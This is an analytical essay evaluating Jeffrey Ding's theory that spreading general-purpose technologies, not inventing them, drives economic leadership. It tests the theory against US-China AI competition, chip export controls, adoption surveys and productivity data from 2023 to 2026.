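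Kang also blames Japan's reluctance to reform its economy. An even more obvious rival explanation is the collapse of Japanese share and property prices in the early 1990s, which left banks with bad loans for years. Slow computerisation probably held Japan back as well, but Japan's case alone cannot show how much each problem contributed to its stagnation.

### A test beyond the great powers

In one chapter of the book, Ding looks for the same pattern in a wider group of countries by comparing the breadth of their software engineering training with how far they had computerised. Countries with broader training tended to use computers more. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen explain in their review that Ding uses the historical chapters to trace how diffusion works and the statistics to assess whether the theory applies more generally.

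The result supports Ding's claim that skills lead to diffusion. It is weaker evidence that diffusion leads to economic leadership, since most countries in a broad sample could not have become the leading power however many computers they bought. The direction of cause is also uncertain, as with the American engineering schools, because firms that buy computers give universities a reason to train programmers.

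### Criticisms and replies

Three industrial revolutions are not many cases for a general theory. Ding can answer that there have been no more, and that each one lets him check several things, including when growth came and how many industries shared in it. The theory could also have failed in Japan's case. But Ding already knew which countries had won when he looked for the institutions responsible for their success.

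Wei and Solingen raise a version of this worry. They would like Ding to say in advance which institutions make skill infrastructure effective, instead of inferring this from the outcome. Ding accepts that he has not done so. He says the institutions have ranged from evening lectures to computer science degrees, and only their function has stayed the same. That makes the theory flexible, perhaps too flexible, because an analyst can nearly always find some useful form of training in a country that succeeded.

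The choice of technologies is open to the same objection. Daniel Drezner argues that unless analysts can recognise a general-purpose technology beforehand, the theory helps explain the past but offers little guidance about the future. Ding replies that researchers have begun to identify such technologies early. Sergio Petralia, for example, counts how many classes of patent use the vocabulary of a given technology. This seems a reasonable method for AI, which already has many uses, but it does less to settle arguments about the nineteenth century.

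Even readers sympathetic to Ding's theory disagree about which technologies drove a country's rise. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024) attributes America's rise before 1914 to electrification, chemicals and the internal combustion engine as well as interchangeable parts, but Ding's article places the main effects of electricity and chemicals later. American factories electrified slowly, which supports Ding's dating, at least for electricity. Ding's thesis notes that leading-sector theorists also give conflicting lists of leading sectors.

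Innovation is also hard to separate from diffusion. A country that dominates a technology early may be better placed to spread it, in which case the early lead would cause the wide use that Ding attributes to skills. Wei and Solingen think Japan's case largely resolves this problem, because Japan led in key industries without spreading computers widely. But the United States was also an innovator, since Intel and Microsoft set the standards for personal computers and American firms led in software. Japan's case shows that leading in hardware was not enough, but it does not show that a country can do equally well with little innovation of its own.

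Drezner also complains that the book leaves out politics. Somebody has to pay for training, and some workers and companies lose when a technology spreads. Ding concedes that this needs more research and offers a partial explanation. Support for a single industry benefits a small group that will lobby for it, while broad training benefits many people a little. He suggests that decentralised education systems may respond faster to new demands for skills. Politicians also have to wait a long time for results. Ding told the GW Hatchet not to expect significant productivity gains from AI before 2030.

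In the book, Ding writes little about military power, which can affect economic leadership directly. Britain's main rivals in the first industrial revolution were France and the Netherlands. France was at war for most of the years from 1792 to 1815 and occupied the Netherlands for much of that time. In his thesis, Ding considers whether foreign threats push states to develop technology, but wars also destroy wealth and cut off trade. The book's narrower focus is fair because Ding set out to explain economic leadership and deals with armed forces separately in his work with Dafoe, but readers cannot predict the balance of power from the book alone.

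Control of supply chains is a more serious omission. Wei and Solingen point out that a country may depend on foreign platforms, standards and components, and they mention disruptions to semiconductor supplies from East Asia. Ding's response does not address this. He does criticise American policymakers for being preoccupied with stopping advanced technology from leaking to China. He thinks they should instead widen the base of AI engineers at home, including by welcoming Chinese students.

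One could defend the theory by saying that skills determine how fast a technology spreads once a country can obtain it. This defense works well enough for machine tools, since a country that had bought a few could learn to make more. Advanced AI chips are much harder to copy, and companies need them to run AI models as well as to train them. A government that restricts chip sales can therefore slow a rival's adoption of AI for as long as the restrictions hold, even if the rival has plenty of good engineers.

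Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI might be a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own diffusion. An AI system can write some of the software a company needs to use AI, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. The more of this work AI does, the less a shortage of engineers will slow a country's adoption of AI, and the more the pace will depend on how much computing power the country can obtain.

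## The United States and China, 2023 to 2026: testing the predictions

In September 2023, before the book came out, Ding applied his theory to China in testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee. He said China had a diffusion deficit, meaning that it was much better at producing innovations than at spreading them through its economy. His written testimony, Ding (2023), *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, likens China to the Soviet Union, whose strong research led outsiders to overrate its technology. If he was right, forecasts based on China's patents, papers and research spending overestimate its long-run growth.

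### Measuring the deficit

Ding started from the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which the World Intellectual Property Organization ranks countries on dozens of indicators. He sorted relevant indicators into two groups and averaged each country's ranks. Innovation included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. Diffusion included the links between universities and businesses. He added several other comparisons:

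| Indicator | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank on innovation (2020 index) | 11.9 | 13.8 |
| Average rank on diffusion (2020 index) | 26.9 | 47.2 |
| World rank for access to and use of information technology (2017 index) | 16 | 83 |
| Firms' adoption of cloud computing (2018) | Over 85% | Less than half the US rate |
| Universities with at least one researcher published at a leading AI conference (2020–21) | 159 | 29 |

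China's average ranking is almost level with that of the United States in innovation but about 20 places lower in diffusion. The United States also ranks 15 places lower in diffusion than in innovation, so by this measure it has a diffusion deficit too, a little under half the size of China's.

Average ranks are a crude measure because a gap of twenty places can reflect a large difference or a small one, and every indicator gets the same weight whether or not it matters for AI. Ding wanted the university figure to account for the quality of teaching, which raw counts of computer science graduates ignore, but one conference paper is evidence of research rather than teaching. His theory stresses the training of many ordinary engineers, and a Chinese technical college could produce hundreds of competent programmers a year without making the list.

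Cloud computing is a better proxy, because many companies reach AI models through cloud services. In a later essay, *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding gives reasons Chinese firms were slow to adopt cloud computing. Censorship and rules on storing data inside China cut small businesses off from foreign services, and large state-owned companies worried about security.

All these figures predate ChatGPT, and China has changed quickly. Ding also listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt. In 2024 China installed about 295,000 industrial robots, more than half the world's total, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Because China has far more factory workers than the United States, this is weaker evidence about robots per worker, but it is hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to automate. The proxies gave good reason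 in 2023 to doubt that China would adopt AI quickly, but they don't measure how quickly it has done so since.

### From years behind to months behind

In 2023 Ding, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Chinese language models trailed the leaders by "years, not months", a claim that did not hold up. They blamed Chinese developers' habit of waiting for Western labs to find new approaches, political limits on speech, a lack of good Chinese-language training data and a shortage of advanced chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1, first released by OpenAI four months earlier. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still months behind the best American ones.

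Ding had already changed his position on this point. In the later essay, he notes that some Chinese models had outscored their strongest Western competitors on certain benchmarks, and he shifts his emphasis to what he calls an "implementation gap". Industrial companies found that general models performed poorly on their specific tasks and were expensive to adapt. He adds that the problem is not unique to China, since only 7% of American respondents in an April 2024 survey used ChatGPT daily. In an interview with Kuo (2025), *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, he again stresses the channels that carry a technology from places like Silicon Valley to places like Iowa City.

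China's progress in building models is compatible with Ding's theory. A country that gets a technology only a few months late can soon overtake the leader if it adopts faster, as in the example of the two countries. A narrow gap in models therefore makes the comparison of adoption more important. But China's progress does weaken Ding's reassurance to the senators that the American lead in AI capabilities should endure.

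### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the United States banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it extended the ban to weaker versions that the chipmaker Nvidia had designed to comply. The controls affected Chinese developers because domestic chips were several generations behind. Ding and Xiao found 17 Chinese language models trained on Nvidia chips and only three trained on Chinese ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money.

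The controls had gaps from the start. Ding told the Senate in 2023 that Chinese groups could still legally rent advanced chips from American cloud companies. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s, a weaker Nvidia chip that could be legally sold to China until October 2023. The United States then loosened its policy. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Meanwhile, Beijing had been discouraging companies from buying Nvidia chips in order to help its own chipmakers.

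*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, cites an estimate that better methods make models about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer whose chip shortage leaves it with a third of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model in about a year, and one with a tenth would need about two years. This assumes that the follower learns the new methods as they appear.

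The best Chinese models are only months behind, so their developers must have had a lot of computing power or made up for the shortage in other ways. One way is to train on the output of American models, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing. The controls have probably delayed Chinese labs without stopping them, and may do more to limit how many Chinese businesses can use AI heavily.

### Who uses AI

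Estimates of how many people use AI in China differ by a factor of more than three. Microsoft estimated that 26.3% of working-age people in the United States and 15.4% in China used generative AI in the first half of 2025, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). That would mean roughly 150 million working-age users in China. But the official count for June 2025 was 515 million people, or 36.5% of the population, according to Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025). Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reported that the count had reached 602 million, or 42.8%, by December.

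Children and pensioners cannot account for such a large difference. Microsoft infers use mainly from Windows computers and then adjusts for other devices, which is difficult in China because people do so much on their phones. Our World in Data warns in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) that Microsoft's coverage of parts of China is limited. The official Chinese figure may instead be too high if it includes people who only encounter AI inside a search engine. Microsoft's numbers support Ding, but the official ones would put China ahead, so it is not yet clear which country has more users per head.

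The American figures are at least consistent over time. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) ranked the United States 24th for AI use in the second half of 2025, behind Spain, Poland and Taiwan, even though it led in models and data centres. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) placed it 21st in early 2026, with 31.3% of working-age people using AI. IT之家 (2026) reported in *微软报告* that the share had reached 33% by the second quarter, but the rank had not changed. The United States looks a little like Ding's description of China, because it builds the best models but ranks 21st in using them.

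Ding's theory is mainly about firms, though, and personal uses of AI, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe, don't add to a country's productivity. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that said they had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function. With the new wording, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*).

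In the same survey, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI, compared with 21% to 23% of those with fewer than 20, according to a chart in Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Ding would expect a shortage of skills to show in small firms. He cites a 2020 report that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized companies had started projects to improve their operations with data-based predictions, but that figure is too old and measures something too different to compare with the American survey.

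### AI Plus

China's leaders seem to share Ding's view that diffusion matters. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan called "AI Plus" to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. It set targets for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and for China to have a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. These are goals for diffusion within a state, whereas China's 2017 AI plan set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

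It is too early to credit the plan with much. The official number of users rose by 266 million in the first half of 2025, before the State Council published the plan, and by 87 million in the second half. DeepSeek's free chatbot, released in January 2025, is a more likely cause of the first-half surge. The targets are also a poor guide to productivity, since China could move much closer to 70% by selling new phones. Better evidence would be a rise in output per worker at small manufacturers outside the big coastal cities after they adopted AI.

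The plan still has advantages. Local governments can subsidise computing power for small firms and order state-owned companies to find uses for AI, and China has invested heavily in AI education, including an undergraduate AI major that universities adopted quickly after 2018. But orders from above can produce systems that nobody uses. Ding's historical cases suggest that broad training works better than targets, though none of them involved a government trying this hard to speed up diffusion.

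### Chinese models abroad

Chinese companies have also spread their models to other countries, usually by publishing the weights. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share of the market in 2025 at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Use of DeepSeek in Africa was two to four times higher than in other regions, helped by the lack of a subscription fee and by partnerships with the Chinese technology company Huawei. DeepSeek had little success in North America, Europe, Israel or South Korea.

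Much of this success came where American companies offer no service or a restricted one, so it is weak evidence of how well Chinese models compete directly with American ones. Low prices may help them do so. Carollo and colleagues report that fewer than 6% of American consumers who use AI choose open models, many of which are Chinese, but that such models' share of use has recently grown a lot on low-cost platforms for software developers.

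Horowitz's first scenario, in which commercial AI spreads widely between states, fits these facts well, although a challenger is doing much of the spreading. The effect is less clear for Ding's question. Foreign users of a free model add little to Chinese productivity, but they may give China influence over technical standards and make other governments less dependent on the United States.

### Small gains so far

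Even in the United States, AI has raised spending more than productivity. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how building data centres had affected the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about three-quarters of that extra spending paid for imports. The construction boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

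These estimates exclude any productivity gains from using AI. Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks such gains have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In July he told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI might have added a total of about half a percentage point to growth since 2019 (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). In the same article, the economist Ilian Mihov was more pessimistic and calculated that total factor productivity was falling in 2026. Carollo and colleagues attribute most of the recent rise in American productivity growth to causes older than generative AI.

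Surveys of managers have found similar results. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Those who used AI themselves averaged only an hour and a half a week. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

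Ding predicted these slow results, and the same thing happened with electric motors before 1919. But results would also be slow if AI turned out to be less useful to most businesses than its makers hope, so they are weak evidence for his theory in particular. Furman's account of individual firms gives the theory more support. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use AI and gained a great deal. Most have barely begun, and some have become less productive for now because they hired people to experiment with AI and have not yet profited from it.

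### Automated research and a lasting lead

Horowitz and Ding both reason from technologies, such as electricity, that only people could improve. If AI can do AI research, the leading country's models will help build the next ones, and a short lead might grow instead of shrinking. In 2018 Horowitz doubted that artificial general intelligence would give one country a decisive lead.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes the possibility more seriously. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he argued that if China could not get millions of chips, the world might be unipolar for a time, with only the United States and its allies having the most powerful models. He thought this lead might last, since AI can help make better AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors by itself. Anthropic would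 benefit if its Chinese rivals were short of chips, but others without that interest have made similar arguments. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors described such a feedback loop month by month in *AI 2027* (2025).

The early stages of this are already visible. Carollo and colleagues write that AI appears to be speeding up research in general, and their examples include the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics and the use of coding tools in AI research.

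Automating AI research could widen the gap between a leader and a follower even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose that models become three times more efficient each year and that the follower is always six months behind. The leader's models are then about 1.7 times as efficient as the follower's. If automation lets the leader make three years of progress in one, a six-month delay would make its models about 5.2 times as efficient. To keep the ratio at 1.7, the follower would have to copy every advance within two months.

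That makes the lead larger but does not make it permanent. If progress later slows, the follower catches up within months unless the leader has meanwhile done something that a rival cannot undo. In *AI 2027*, China steals an American model and stays only months behind, so the United States has no safe margin even in this scenario.

Research may also not speed up so much. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in a 2025 paper for the research group Forethought, argued that this depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If doubling the total research effort more than doubles software efficiency, AI systems doing the research can keep accelerating their own progress. If efficiency less than doubles, progress slows unless somebody adds more chips.

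Chips may be the tighter limit anyway. AI researchers test new methods by running many small training experiments, so a company with a million automated researchers would still have to ration its computing power among them. Electricity is another constraint, and it favours China, which generates more than twice as much as the United States. America's advantage in chips and China's in electricity could partly offset each other, although a country can usually build power stations faster than it can learn to make the most advanced chips.

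The speed at which rivals catch up is the best evidence so far against a lasting lead. DeepSeek matched o1 within months, but it could study what o1 did. A company that kept its best model for internal research, instead of giving limited access to it as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, would give rivals less to copy. The time rivals take to match public models therefore may not predict how long they would take to match secret ones.

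Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that however fast the models improve, hospitals, banks and factories can adopt them only as fast as people and institutions change, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, a country with much better models might gain little from them for years, which would give its rivals time to catch up. The argument is strong for the economy as a whole but weaker for uses that need few people to change their habits, such as breaking into computer networks or doing AI research.

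### Do engineers still matter?

Wei and Solingen ask whether AI could drive its own diffusion. The answer matters a great deal for China, which was short of 5 million AI specialists, according to a Chinese ministry's estimate cited by Ding. If AI agents could do those jobs, and Chinese companies had the chips to run them, America's advantage in training specialists would shrink.

Coding agents have spread fast. Microsoft counted 83,000 merged contributions associated with them on the software platform GitHub in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026. Yet US employment of software developers rose 8.5% in 2025, to a record of about 2.2 million. Companies seem to have wanted more software because it became cheaper, so for now agents look more like complements to engineers than substitutes for them.

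Writing code is also only part of adopting AI. Someone who knows how a shipyard or an insurance office works has to decide what to change, much as factory managers had to rearrange their machines before electric motors raised productivity. The firms that Furman describes as less productive for now had hired people to work on AI but had not yet found a good use for it, which suggests that they lacked knowledge of their own operations as well as technical skill.
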